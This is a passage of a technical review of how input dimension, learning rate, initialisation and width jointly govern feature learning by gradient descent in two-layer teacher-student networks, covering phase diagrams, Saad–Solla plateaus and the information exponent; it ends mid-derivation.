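# Feature learning by gradient descent in high-dimensional two-layer networks: how input dimension, learning rate, initialisation and neuron count must scale together

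## The setting: hidden features, two-layer networks and what counts as recovery

Feature learning happens when a neural network learns, during training, to represent its input through the few quantities that matter for the task. In a two-layer network, each unit of the first layer (a neuron) has one weight per input coordinate, and together these weights define a direction in the space of inputs. The network learns a feature when some of these directions turn towards the ones on which the correct answers depend. Whether gradient descent turns them, and how fast, depends jointly on the number of input coordinates, the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and the number of neurons. Researchers in statistics, physics and computer science have worked out many of these joint conditions, nearly all of them for one model problem that is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

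### Data with hidden directions

Each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. A cloud of such points looks the same from every direction, so the inputs alone hold no clue to which directions matter. Only the labels do. The label y depends on x through P hidden directions v_1, …, v_P, the target features, which have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another:

y = g(v_1·x, …, v_P·x) + noise

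Here v·x is the inner product, the coordinate of x along v, and g is the link function. Statisticians call this a single-index model when P = 1 and a multi-index model when P is larger. A standard single-index example is phase retrieval, y = (v·x)², where the measurements lose the sign of v·x. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses the multi-index model to formalise a common belief about deep learning, that networks first find a low-dimensional representation of the data and then fit a model within it.

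Much of the theory narrows g to a sum. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, use

y = a_1 σ(v_1·x) + … + a_P σ(v_P·x)

with non-negative strengths a_p whose squares add up to 1. This target is itself a two-layer network with P neurons, which is why the literature speaks of a teacher (the network that produces the labels) and a student (the network in training). Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, use the same setup with equal strengths, and require the student to have at least as many neurons as the teacher so that a perfect copy exists. In general the number of neurons m has no connection with P.

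### The network, two losses and one gradient step

The student computes

f(x) = c_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + c_m σ(w_m·x)

where w_i is the first-layer weight vector of neuron i, c_i is its second-layer weight, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation (for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero). The w_i start as random vectors of length 1.

Two losses recur. The squared loss on one example is ½(y − f(x))². The correlation loss is 1 − y f(x), which rewards the network for outputs that agree with the label. With learning rate η, one gradient step on a single example changes a first-layer weight as follows:

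squared loss: w_i ← w_i + η c_i (y − f(x)) σ′(w_i·x) x

correlation loss: w_i ← w_i + η c_i y σ′(w_i·x) x

Many analyses then rescale w_i to length 1, so that only its direction changes.

The two updates differ by the term with f(x), and Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, point out that the average of that term can be computed without labels. All the information in the average gradient about the hidden directions therefore comes from the product of the label with σ′(w_i·x) x. This is why theorists often replace the squared loss with the easier correlation loss. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, justify the swap for single-index targets by the symmetry of the Gaussian, and add that the two losses behave alike when the second layer starts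 small, since f(x) is then close to zero. The swap has a drawback when there are many features. Under the correlation loss, a feature that one neuron has already fitted keeps pulling the other neurons towards it, whereas under the squared loss it drops out of the error y − f(x) and no longer affects them.

### Overlap, and why a random start is nearly blind

The overlap q between a neuron and a target feature is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For Gaussian inputs, the average loss depends on the first-layer weights only through the inner products between neurons and features and among the neurons themselves. A network with m = 10 neurons, P = 3 features and d = 1,000 has 10,000 first-layer weights, but its expected error depends on them only through 85 inner products.

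At the start, every overlap is small. If the feature is the first coordinate axis, the overlap of a unit vector is its first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and in a random vector they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about d^(-1/2), which is 0.03 at d = 1,000 and 0.001 at d = 1,000,000. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, note that the chance of a substantial overlap at random is exponentially small in the dimension. For an overlap of one half at d = 1,000, it is below 1 in 10^60. Extra neurons don't help much, since the best of 1,000 random ones reaches only about 0.1 at d = 1,000.

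How much harm a small overlap does depends on the shape of the link function, and the tool for measuring this is the Hermite expansion. Hermite polynomials are the natural building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable z. Up to degree 4 they are:

| Degree | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| 0 | h_0(z) = 1 |
| 1 | h_1(z) = z |
| 2 | h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 |
| 3 | h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 |
| 4 | h_4(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24 |

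The square roots, which some authors leave out, make the average of h_j(z)² equal to 1. The average of h_j(z) h_k(z) is 0 when j and k differ. Any reasonable function σ is a sum α_0 h_0 + α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + …, where the coefficient α_j is the average of σ(z) h_j(z).

If w and v are unit vectors with overlap q, then the average of h_j(w·x) h_j(v·x) over Gaussian inputs is q^j. Most of the theory relies on this fact about the polynomials. For example, when j = 2, the variables w·x and v·x are Gaussian with correlation q, so the average of the product of their squares is 1 + 2q². The definition of h_2 requires subtracting 1 and dividing by 2, which leaves q².

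For a single neuron whose activation equals the link function, the average squared loss is therefore, apart from a constant for the noise,

α_1²(1 − q) + α_2²(1 − q²) + α_3²(1 − q³) + …

and the whole d-dimensional problem has collapsed to one number, q. The slope of this expression is the pull towards the feature. If σ contains a degree-1 term, the pull at the start does not depend on d. If σ is h_2 alone, the pull is 2q, or 0.06 at d = 1,000. For h_3 it is 3q², or 0.003, and for h_4 about 0.0001. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, describe the random start as a "mediocrity zone" next to a saddle point of the loss, where the slope is almost flat, and the flatness increases with the lowest degree present in the link function (its information exponent). Meanwhile a single example pushes the neuron along x, a vector of length about √d, nearly all of which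 has nothing to do with v.

With several features and neurons the same fact gives a longer formula. Write q_ip for the overlap of neuron i with feature p, and r_il for the overlap between neurons i and l. In the additive model of Ren and colleagues, each degree j contributes to the average squared loss α_j² times

½ Σ a_p² − Σ a_p c_i q_ip^j + ½ Σ c_i c_l r_il^j

where the sums run over all features and neurons. The middle sum attracts neurons to features. The last sum makes neurons with second-layer weights of the same sign repel each other when they point the same way, and the correlation loss lacks it.

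### Weak recovery, strong recovery, specialisation

Ben Arous and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves weak recovery if, with probability approaching 1, its overlap with the feature stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. Tsiolis and colleagues instead count an overlap of 1/polylog d (one over a power of the logarithm of d) as weak recovery, and 1 − ε for a small ε as strong. If the link function is even, as in phase retrieval, v and −v produce identical labels, so only the absolute value of the overlap matters.

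Weak recovery usually takes up most of training, but it does not make the network a good predictor. Suppose the target is h_3(v·x) and the network is one neuron that computes h_3 in its own direction. Even with the best second-layer weight, 98% of the variance of the labels remains unexplained at an overlap of 0.5, and 47% at 0.9. Weak recovery also does not always lead to strong recovery. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the neuron's activation differs from the link function in a way that makes the loss q⁴ − q² plus a constant, where q is the overlap. The loss is lowest at q = 1/√2, about 0.71. Gradient descent leaves the random start, settles there, and stays for longer than any fixed power of d.

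When there are several features, recovery can mean two things. The weaker is recovering the subspace that the features span. Two neurons along v_1 + v_2 and v_1 − v_2 capture the plane of v_1 and v_2 completely, yet each has an overlap of only 0.71 with both features. The stronger is specialisation, where different neurons align with different features. In the main theorem of Ren and colleagues, for every feature that the network recovers, there is one neuron whose overlap with it ends close to 1 and whose second-layer weight ends close to the feature's strength a_p. But training can stall for a long time in states where no neuron has specialised, as Veiga and colleagues recall from earlier work on narrow networks.

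Specialisation is a meaningful goal only for some link functions. For the target (v_1·x)² + (v_2·x)², any two perpendicular directions in the same plane give the same labels, so the labels determine only the plane, not the individual features. Terms of degree 3 or more in an additive target remove this ambiguity, and Ren and colleagues assume a lowest degree above 2.

### The baseline: what a network can do without learning features

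A two-layer network can fit data while its first-layer weights barely move. In this kernel regime, also known as lazy training, a first-order Taylor expansion around the random initialisation approximates the network well. The expansion is linear in the trained parameters, so training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of functions determined by the initialisation.

The scale of the output determines whether a wide network ends up in the lazy regime. With a factor 1/√m in front of the sum, the m neurons can together change the output by a fixed amount if each moves only about 1/√m, which is very little in a wide network. With a factor 1/m, each neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink with m. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) contrasts these two infinite-width limits, known as the lazy and mean-field limits.

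Lazy training needs many examples in high dimension. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that with a sample size n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), leaving a small margin at either end, kernel methods of this type fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. Learning a polynomial of degree D therefore takes about d^D examples. Their inputs lie uniformly on a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimension is close to the Gaussian case. A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot favour the hidden one, so it must in effect estimate a coefficient for every polynomial of the relevant degree. In 1,000 variables there are about 167 million monomials of degree 3. The target x_1³ − 3x_1 depends on a single coordinate, but with fewer than roughly d³ examples (a billion at d = 1,000) these methods do no better on it than a constant guess.

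Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations at d = 30 and d = 50 with the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates as the target. The linearised network did not beat the constant guess. When they set the first-layer weights by hand along the coordinate axes and fitted only the second layer, the error fell well below that of the constant guess. So the linearised network failed because it lacked first-layer weights in the right directions. Setting the weights by hand required knowing the target, so the experiment did not test whether gradient descent would have found the axes.

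Gradient descent does find the hidden features for some targets. Misiakiewicz and Montanari compare it with linearised training when the target is a single neuron, σ(v·x). If σ is bounded and smooth with positive slope everywhere, gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns the target from about d log d examples. A linearised network cannot learn it from any number of examples that is a power of d, because σ is not a polynomial. Very wide networks behave like their linearisation only under the 1/√m scaling, so this result does not imply that adding neurons makes a network worse. This target is an easy case, though. Its positive slope guarantees a degree-1 Hermite term, so the initial pull towards v does not fade with d.

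Any method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, because a hidden direction has d unknown coordinates. Bruna and Hsu report that on the order of dP examples are enough to recover P directions, given unlimited computing time. Gradient descent generally needs between d and d^D examples. In its simplest version, the number depends on the lowest degree in the link function, whereas the number a kernel method needs depends on the highest, so learning features helps most when the two degrees are far apart.

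### Scaling notation and the many learning rates

Conditions in this field are stated in powers of d. O(d) means at most a constant times d, Ω(d) means at least a constant times d, and Θ(d) means both. We write a ≪ b when a/b goes to zero as d grows. A tilde, as in Õ(d), hides powers of log d. The hidden factors can be large in practice. For example, (log d)³ is about 330 at d = 1,000. The looser definition of weak recovery has a similar problem, since 1/(log d)² is about 0.02 at d = 1,000, which is less than the overlap of a random start.

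Learning rates need more care, because authors scale their networks differently and the same number can mean very different step sizes. Suppose that a network has a factor A in front of its output and first-layer weights of length R, and that each neuron computes σ(w·x/R). A gradient step at rate γ moves w by γA/R times the second-layer weight, the error, the slope σ′ and x. Dividing by R gives the movement of the unit vector w/R, so the rate for weights of length 1 is

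η = γA/R²

| Output | Length of first-layer weights | Rate as written | Value of η | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | γ | γ | Ren and colleagues (their weights vary in length, but the length cancels) |
| Factor 1/m | 1 | γ | γ/m | Montanari and Wang |
| Factor 1/m, absent from the update | 1 | γ | γ | Misiakiewicz and Montanari; Tsiolis and colleagues |
| Factor 1/m | √d | γ | γ/(m d) | Veiga and colleagues |
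| Factor 1/√m | 1 | γ | γ/√m | Lazy training |
| Factor 1/√m | √d | γ | γ/(√m d) | Lazy training, inputs divided by √d |
| Single neuron | 1 | δ/d | 2δ/d | Ben Arous and colleagues (squared loss without the ½) |

With m = 100 and d = 1,000, a learning rate of 1 in Veiga and colleagues' convention is η = 0.00001, while a rate of 1 in Montanari and Wang's is η = 0.01. The conversion equates how far a neuron turns for a given error and second-layer weight, but it does not make the networks equivalent, because the factor in front of the output also sets the size of f(x) and therefore affects the error that drives the next step.

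## Learning rate against neuron count: when signal outweighs noise

A single example moves a neuron's weights mostly in directions unrelated to the target features. Over many steps, the small useful part adds up and the rest partly cancels. Whether it cancels enough depends on the learning rate. Veiga and colleagues worked out how small the learning rate must be when the input dimension and the neuron count grow together, and they presented the answer as a phase diagram with one region for each kind of outcome.

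### The two terms in one step

Their network averages its neurons, f(x) = (1/m)(σ(w_1·x) + … + σ(w_m·x)), with every second-layer weight held at 1, and the target averages P neurons in the same way. With first-layer weights rescaled to length about 1, and e = y − f(x) for the error on the current example, the squared-loss update is

w_i ← w_i + η e σ′(w_i·x) x

Taking the inner product with a feature v_p shows how the neuron's alignment with that feature changes:

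change in w_i·v_p = η e σ′(w_i·x) (v_p·x)

None of the factors after η grows with d. The inner product of two neurons, w_i·w_l, changes by

η e [σ′(w_i·x)(w_l·x) + σ′(w_l·x)(w_i·x)] + η² e² σ′(w_i·x) σ′(w_l·x) |x|²

The last term appears because both neurons have moved along the same x. Since |x|² is close to d, its size is η²d.

The terms proportional to η are the signal. On average they match gradient flow (gradient descent on the expected loss, in infinitely small steps), and they reduce the error. Because these terms are linear in e, random label errors average out. The η² term is the noise. It contains e², so label errors of either sign accumulate. When i and l are the same neuron, this term is never negative. It lengthens the neuron's weight vector without turning it towards any feature, which lowers the overlap because the overlap is a cosine.

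Noise divided by signal is ηd, so the dividing line is a learning rate of about 1/d. In Veiga and colleagues' own convention η = γ/(md), and the ratio becomes γ/m. They let m grow like d^κ and γ like d^(−δ), where a negative δ means a rate that grows with d. The two terms then scale as follows:

signal: d^−(1+κ+δ)

noise: d^−(1+2(κ+δ))

Only the sum κ + δ appears, because η equals d^−(1+κ+δ). Adding neurons at a fixed η changes neither the signal nor the noise. At a fixed γ, it reduces the noise relative to the signal, but only because the factor 1/m in front of the output shortens every neuron's step.

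### Four regimes

When κ + δ is positive, η is far below 1/d and the signal dominates. One unit of rescaled time takes 1/η steps, during which the noise contributes only about d^−(κ+δ). Training therefore needs n ~ d^(1+κ+δ) examples, and the error tends to zero as d grows, even with noisy labels. Veiga and colleagues call this perfect learning. The name is accurate only if gradient flow reaches zero error on its own, because a small learning rate removes the noise but not any saddles or bad minima of the expected loss.

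On the line κ + δ = 0, signal and noise have the same size. The error falls and then plateaus. For a fixed number of neurons, the height of the plateau is proportional to γΔ, where Δ is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise the plateau disappears, because the noise term shrinks with the error e during training.

When κ + δ is between −1/2 and 0, noise dominates. Within about 1/(η²d) steps, it substantially changes the neurons' lengths and their inner products with one another. The signal has almost no effect in that time, so the neurons' inner products with the target features stay at their starting values and the network learns nothing about the target.

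The theory makes no prediction when κ + δ is below −1/2. The length of a single step is about η√d, and at κ + δ = −1/2 this equals 1, the length of the neuron. Below that value, steps are longer, so each new example can overwrite the neuron, and no smooth curve describes the training.

For 8 neurons and d = 1,000, with γ = 8d^(−δ) as in the authors' simulations, the numbers are:

| δ (κ = 0) | γ | Signal per step, η | Noise per step, η²d | Steps per unit of time | Regime |
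|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 | 31,600 | Perfect learning |
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 | 5,600 | Perfect learning |
| 0 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | Plateau |
| −1/4 | 45 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 32 | Noise dominates |
| −1/2 | 253 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | Limit of the theory |

Going from δ = 0 to δ = 1/2 makes the noise 32 times smaller relative to the signal. It lowers the final error by the same factor but takes 32 times as many examples, so the final error scales as dΔ/n. Veiga and colleagues therefore advise choosing a point on the perfect-learning side but close to the line.

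If the network has 800 neurons and γ stays at 8, η falls to 0.00001, the noise-to-signal ratio falls to 0.01, and a unit of time takes 100,000 steps. If γ rises to 800, the network returns to the plateau line, with the same η as the 8-neuron network.

### The convergence theorem

The argument so far compares sizes. The theorem behind it shows that the random path of the inner products stays close to the solution of a set of ordinary differential equations, which contain the averages of the signal and noise terms. Let δt be the amount of rescaled time that passes in one step. The theorem requires that

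- δt is at least a constant times the larger of η and η²d;
- the activation σ is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded;
- the right-hand side of the differential equations is Lipschitz too.

Then, for any fixed time horizon τ and all steps up to τ/δt, the largest gap between an actual inner product and its predicted value is on average at most

e^(Cτ) · log(m) · √δt

with a constant C that does not depend on d or m. The equations must also have a solution that stays bounded. On the plateau line the bound shrinks like d^(−1/2) log d, and in the perfect-learning region faster. In the noise-dominated region √δt equals η√d, the length of one step, and the guarantee gets weaker as the learning rate rises. At κ + δ = −3/8 it shrinks only like d^(−1/8), apart from logarithms, so halving it takes a 256-fold increase in d.

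For ReLU, the third assumption fails wherever two neurons point in exactly the same direction, and a network with more neurons than features tends towards such states as it specialises. Veiga and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the assumption to hold, that the matrix of all inner products stays safely invertible, but they concede this is unrealistic during specialisation and when m is much larger than d. For the smooth activation in their simulations, the assumption can be checked directly, because the equations have explicit formulas.

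The factor e^(Cτ) also limits the result, unless τ stays fixed as d grows. If some phase of training lasts a·log d units of time, the factor becomes d^(Ca), and there is then no guarantee on the plateau line unless Ca is below 1/2.

### Simulations

Most of the simulations use 8 neurons, 4 perpendicular target features and the activation erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve for which the differential equations have closed formulas. With δ = 1/2 and Δ = 0.001, Veiga and colleagues ran d = 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and the error curves moved closer to the noiseless prediction as d increased. They then plotted the final error against d on logarithmic axes, where the theory predicts a straight line of slope −δ:

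| Label noise Δ | Slope for δ = 1/2 (predicted −0.5) | Slope for δ = 1/4 (predicted −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.458 | −0.201 |
| 0.001 | −0.494 | −0.295 |
| 0.01 | −0.497 | −0.201 |

The slopes for δ = 1/2 are close to the prediction. Those for δ = 1/4 miss it by nearly a fifth, some above and some below, and the misses show no trend with noise level. The effect is hard to measure at these sizes because the predicted error for δ = 1/4 falls by a factor of only 1.8 from d = 100 to d = 1,000, compared with 3.2 for δ = 1/2. The runs are consistent with a power law in d but don't determine its exponent precisely for δ = 1/4.

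All these fits keep the neuron count at 8, so they test only the learning-rate axis of the diagram. The number of equations grows with m², so wide networks have too many to solve, and Veiga and colleagues simulate them at d = 100 instead. With 1,000 neurons and γ = 10 (η = 0.0001), the error kept falling. At γ = 1,000 (η = 0.01), the same network is on the plateau line. A network of 316 neurons with η = 0.03 is in the noise-dominated region, but its final error was similar to that on the plateau line, because noise exceeds signal there by a factor of only 3 and the signal still has an effect. A network of 158 neurons with η = 1.6, far into the region without equations, got stuck at a higher error.

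The noise-dominated region is equally hard to see with 8 neurons. In simulations at δ = −3/8 with d up to 4,000, the curves approached the predicted failure only slowly, as the d^(−1/8) bound suggests. At practical sizes, the transition at η = 1/d is gradual, and a learning rate a few times higher does not yet cause failure.

### Saad and Solla's equations and the two plateaus

David Saad and Sara Solla derived the differential equations for the point κ = δ = 0, where the number of neurons is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to 1/d, in 1995, long before the diagram. Their argument was heuristic. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved the equations correct. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a bounded activation with two bounded derivatives, a bounded starting state, and neuron counts and learning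 rates that stay fixed as d grows. Under these assumptions, training deviates from the equations by at most a constant divided by √d over any fixed multiple of d steps. In a single run with d = 784 and 4 target features, the measured error followed the predicted curve closely. The later theorem of Veiga and colleagues drops the boundedness of the activation, allows m and γ to vary with d, and repairs some gaps in the earlier proof.

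Training at this point of the diagram typically passes through two plateaus with different causes. On the first, the unspecialised plateau, every neuron has about the same overlap with every feature. For an activation such as erf, which has a degree-1 Hermite term, the linear part of the target points along the sum v_1 + … + v_P, and all neurons learn that direction first. With P = 4, each neuron then has an overlap of about 0.5 with each feature, and the network is close to a linear function. Veiga and colleagues warn against confusing this with lazy training, because the weights have changed considerably, but all neurons have learned the same function.

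Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, describe Saad and Solla's explanation of the plateau. The symmetric state is an unstable fixed point of the equations, and the network leaves it when small initial differences between the overlaps grow exponentially. The time to leave therefore depends on the logarithm of the initial difference, so making that difference ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by a constant amount. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, plot the process for two features. All neurons first move towards the point where both overlaps are 0.71, and then split evenly between the two features.

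The phase diagram describes the second plateau, which comes after specialisation. A smaller learning rate lowers this plateau but does not remove the first, which then lasts for more steps.

Goldt and colleagues also calculated the height of the second plateau for erf networks in which only the first layer trains. Their output is a plain sum of neurons, without the factor 1/m. In terms of η, the final error for small rates and weak label noise is

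(Δ η d / 2π) · (m − P + P/√3)

where the error is half the mean squared difference between network and noiseless target. Take 4 features and ηd = 0.05. A network of 4 neurons ends at 0.018Δ and one of 8 neurons at 0.05Δ, nearly three times higher. The 4 surplus neurons have nothing to learn, since the ideal network would set their weights to zero, but they still pick up fluctuations from the labels and pass them on to the output.

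If η shrinks in proportion to 1/(md), the formula levels off at about 0.16Δ as m grows, rather than going to zero. In simulations by Goldt and colleagues, the error likewise rose with width before levelling off when the learning rate was divided by the number of neurons. The dividing line therefore lies near η = 1/(md) when the output is a plain sum of neurons, and near 1/d when it is an average. A rule for the learning rate thus has to specify the factor in front of the output. It also depends on the second layer being frozen, since the final error of the erf networks no longer grew with the neuron count when both layers were trained.

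### Mean-field and maximal-update scaling

The mean-field limit lies in the perfect-learning region. In this limit, a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of neurons evolves in the d-dimensional weight space, and the error goes to zero under suitable conditions on the starting distribution. Arnaboldi and colleagues connected this description to Saad and Solla's equations. They showed that, as long as ηd stays bounded, one set of equations for the inner products approximates training with an error of about √η, whether η is small because d is large, m is large or γ is small. As m grows, these equations become the mean-field equation.

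Practitioners usually encounter this limit as a recipe for scaling up. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives one from three requirements as a network widens: the inputs to its hidden neurons start at a finite size, its output changes at a finite rate, and the inputs to its hidden neurons also change at a finite rate. Suppose the output carries an extra factor m^(−a) beyond the usual 1/√m. Any a can satisfy the first two requirements, but the hidden neurons' inputs then change at a rate proportional to m^(a−1/2). Only a = 1/2 keeps this rate finite and nonzero, which gives the mean-field factor of 1/m. Maximal-update parameterisation is a version of this recipe that distributes the powers of m so that the learning rate needs no retuning as the network grows. For two layers, both recipes keep η constant as m increases.

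Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, classified scalings by how far the first-layer weights move relative to their initial length. As the neuron count m goes to infinity, this relative distance tends to zero in one region (linear) and to infinity in another (condensed). It stays finite on the boundary, where mean-field scaling lies. In a demonstration with 1,000 neurons and four data points with one-dimensional inputs, the neurons' directions hardly changed under lazy scaling. Far inside the condensed region, the active neurons gathered at a few directions.

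The diagrams of Luo and colleagues and of Veiga and colleagues describe different settings. Luo and colleagues keep the dataset and the input dimension fixed and follow gradient flow, so their diagram includes neither a learning rate nor noise from individual examples. Halverson's conditions likewise involve only powers of the width. They guarantee that neurons move, but don't determine the direction. At d = 1,000 and η = 0.001, with errors of order 1, a single example moves a neuron by about 0.03, almost all of it at right angles to the features. A thousand such steps in random directions add up to a distance of about 1, the neuron's own length. The neuron has then moved far enough to satisfy any criterion based only on width, but it may not overlap usefully with any feature, so in high dimension η must also satisfy a condition that depends on d.

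### A critical step size beyond teacher and student

The line η ~ 1/d also arises outside teacher-student networks. In *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) proved a limit theorem for any problem with a fixed number of summary quantities, such as overlaps and lengths, whose average changes depend only on those quantities. Each such problem has at most one critical scaling of the learning rate as a power of the dimension. At smaller learning rates, the summary quantities follow gradient flow. At the critical scaling, a correction appears, which Ben Arous and colleagues compare to the variance term of Veiga and colleagues. The theorem does not cover larger rates, because the correction then has no finite limit. Veiga and colleagues get equations for those rates by shortening the unit of time until the noise is finite and the signal vanishes.

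The simplest example shows how the correction can destroy learning altogether. Each observation is a d×d matrix Y = λvvᵀ + W, where v is a hidden direction of length 1, λ is the strength of the signal and W has standard Gaussian entries. The algorithm adjusts a vector u so that uuᵀ approximates Y. Let a = u·v, and let r² be the squared length of the part of u at right angles to v. With a step size of c/d, the limiting equations are

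da/dt = 4a(λ − a² − r²)

d(r²)/dt = −8(a² + r²)(r² − c)

Under gradient flow, c is 0, the useless part r² dies out, and a² goes to λ from any start with a ≠ 0. At the critical step size, r² settles at c instead, so a² can reach only λ − c, and the overlap decays to zero if λ is below c. For λ = 0.8, a step size of 0.5/d leads to a² = 0.3, while 1/d leads to a² = 0. Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues at d = 1,500, with a step size of 1/d, show both outcomes, with the overlap persisting for λ above 1 and decaying for λ below 1. With tensors of order three or more in place of matrices, the correction can pull even a vector with a substantial initial overlap back to zero, though this barrier vanishes as c goes to zero.

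Another of their examples is a classification task modelled on the XOR function, where four clusters of points form two classes that no straight boundary separates. A small two-layer network initialised with random Gaussian weights ends up at a poor classifier with probability 29/32, but this probability goes to zero as the number of neurons grows. With more neurons, it is more likely that some of them start on the right side of each divide, a benefit that the ratio of noise to signal does not capture.

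### The starting overlap

The largest gap in the phase diagram concerns initialisation. In their main simulations, Veiga and colleagues built the starting weights as random combinations of the target's own weight vectors, so that runs at different d would start from the same overlaps. Each neuron therefore lay entirely within the space of the 4 features, with a typical overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.03 for a random direction at d = 1,000. The authors call this choice artificial and say that it shortens the first plateau. They also say that random Gaussian weights leave the overall picture unchanged, but their example, on the plateau line, uses erf. Its degree-1 term makes it an easy case, so the example is weak evidence about harder targets.

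If all overlaps with the features are exactly zero at the start, the differential equations do not distinguish between perpendicular features of equal strength, so a neuron gains the same overlap with v_1 as with v_2. The neurons reach the unspecialised plateau and never leave it. If the activation has no degree-1 term, they may not even reach the plateau, as Arnaboldi and colleagues observe that zero overlap is often a fixed point. Random initial weights have zero overlap with the features in the limit that the theorem describes. At any finite d the network does escape, but only after a time that grows with d and so lies beyond the fixed horizon τ. Arnaboldi and colleagues also point out that, once the initial overlaps are given, the equations for small learning rates do not contain d, so high dimension makes learning harder only through the initial overlaps.

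A small starting overlap also changes the balance between signal and noise. The condition ηd ≪ 1 came from comparing the noise with a signal of order η, but the signal is that large only once the overlaps are substantial. Zhou and colleagues study the earlier stage, in networks where both m and P grow in proportion to d. These networks first learn the linear part of the target and then the quadratic part. Their weights then match those of the target up to a rotation that mixes the neurons, and every overlap is still only about d^(−1/2). The next term in the activation's Hermite expansion, of degree j ≥ 3, separates the features. For a neuron with overlap q, this term supplies a signal proportional to ηq^(j−1), while the noise shrinks the overlap at a rate proportional to η²q. The signal exceeds the noise only if η is below a constant times q^(j−2).

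The largest initial overlap of a neuron with any feature is about √(log m / m), so for j = 3 the largest safe learning rate, in the paper's convention, falls roughly as m^(−1/2). At that rate, specialisation takes on the order of m³/log m steps. The derivation is heuristic and assumes Gaussian statistics for the overlaps, and noise mattered less in the simulations than it predicts. At a fixed rate of 0.1, with j from 3 to 6 and up to 560 neurons in 560 dimensions, specialisation times followed the noise-free formula, which for j = 3 grows as m^2.5 up to logarithms. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the linear and quadratic parts already learned, which damp the gradient's fluctuations, though they estimate only by a constant factor.

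## Training length from a random start: the information exponent

A learning rate below 1/d controls the noise once a neuron overlaps substantially with a feature. At a random start, the overlap is only about d^(-1/2), so the signal can be far weaker. When it is, the learning rate must be even smaller, and training takes longer. The target's information exponent mainly determines how much longer.

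### Working out the exponent

The information exponent k of a link function g is the lowest degree above 0 in its Hermite expansion. Equivalently, k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z) h_j(z) is not zero.

| Link function | Hermite expansion | Degree | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | h_1 | 1 | 1 |
| z² − 1 | √2 h_2 | 2 | 2 |
| z³ | 3h_1 + √6 h_3 | 3 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z | √6 h_3 | 3 | 3 |
| z⁹ | 945 h_1 + higher terms | 9 | 1 |
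| z² exp(−z²) | constant + multiple of h_4 + higher terms | not a polynomial | 4 |

The information exponent k of a polynomial never exceeds its degree but can be far below it. For example, z⁹ has k = 1, so online SGD needs about d examples to learn it, while a kernel method needs about d⁹. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes the degree-1 Hermite term and raises k from 1 to 3. ReLU and the sigmoid have k = 1, and the absolute value has k = 2.

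The information exponent k describes behaviour at large d, because its definition depends on which coefficients are exactly zero. The target z³ − 2.9z has k = 1, since it is the degree-3 Hermite polynomial z³ − 3z plus a small degree-1 term, 0.1z. At d = 1,000 the degree-1 term pulls a randomly initialised neuron with strength 0.01 and the degree-3 term pulls with strength 0.018, so training begins much as it would for k = 3. The degree-1 term dominates only at much larger d. At d = 1,000,000 its pull is more than 500 times as strong as that of the degree-3 term.

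The coefficients also must not shrink as d grows. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) study the target sin(√d v·x), whose exponent is 1 but whose degree-1 coefficient is exponentially small in d. They prove that a two-layer network trained on this target with the correlation loss and η ≤ 1/d makes essentially no progress for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

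Ben Arous and colleagues define k as the order of the first non-zero derivative of the average loss with respect to the overlap q, evaluated at q = 0. This version also covers neurons whose activation differs from the link function. Each degree then contributes the product of the two functions' coefficients, so a degree counts only if both functions contain it. For a neuron with activation h_1 + h_4 and the target h_2 + h_4, the exponent is 4. ReLU has no degree-3 term, so the target h_3(v·x) contributes nothing to the average gradient of a ReLU neuron without a bias. The definition also applies to problems without a network, such as separating two Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, where the exponent is 2 if the clusters are equally large and 1 if they are not.

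### The learning rate and the number of steps

Take a single neuron with weight vector w of length 1, second-layer weight 1 and an activation equal to the link function. On each example it moves by ηg, where g is the part of the gradient step at right angles to w. The average of g along the feature v is the slope of the average loss, which for small q is proportional to q^(k−1). The signal in one step is therefore

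increase in q ≈ η q^(k−1)

The vector g has length about √d and is at right angles to w, so the new weight vector has length √(1 + η²d) by Pythagoras' theorem. Rescaling it to length 1 divides every overlap by this number, which costs

decrease in q ≈ η² d q

apart from a factor of ½. The increase exceeds the decrease only if
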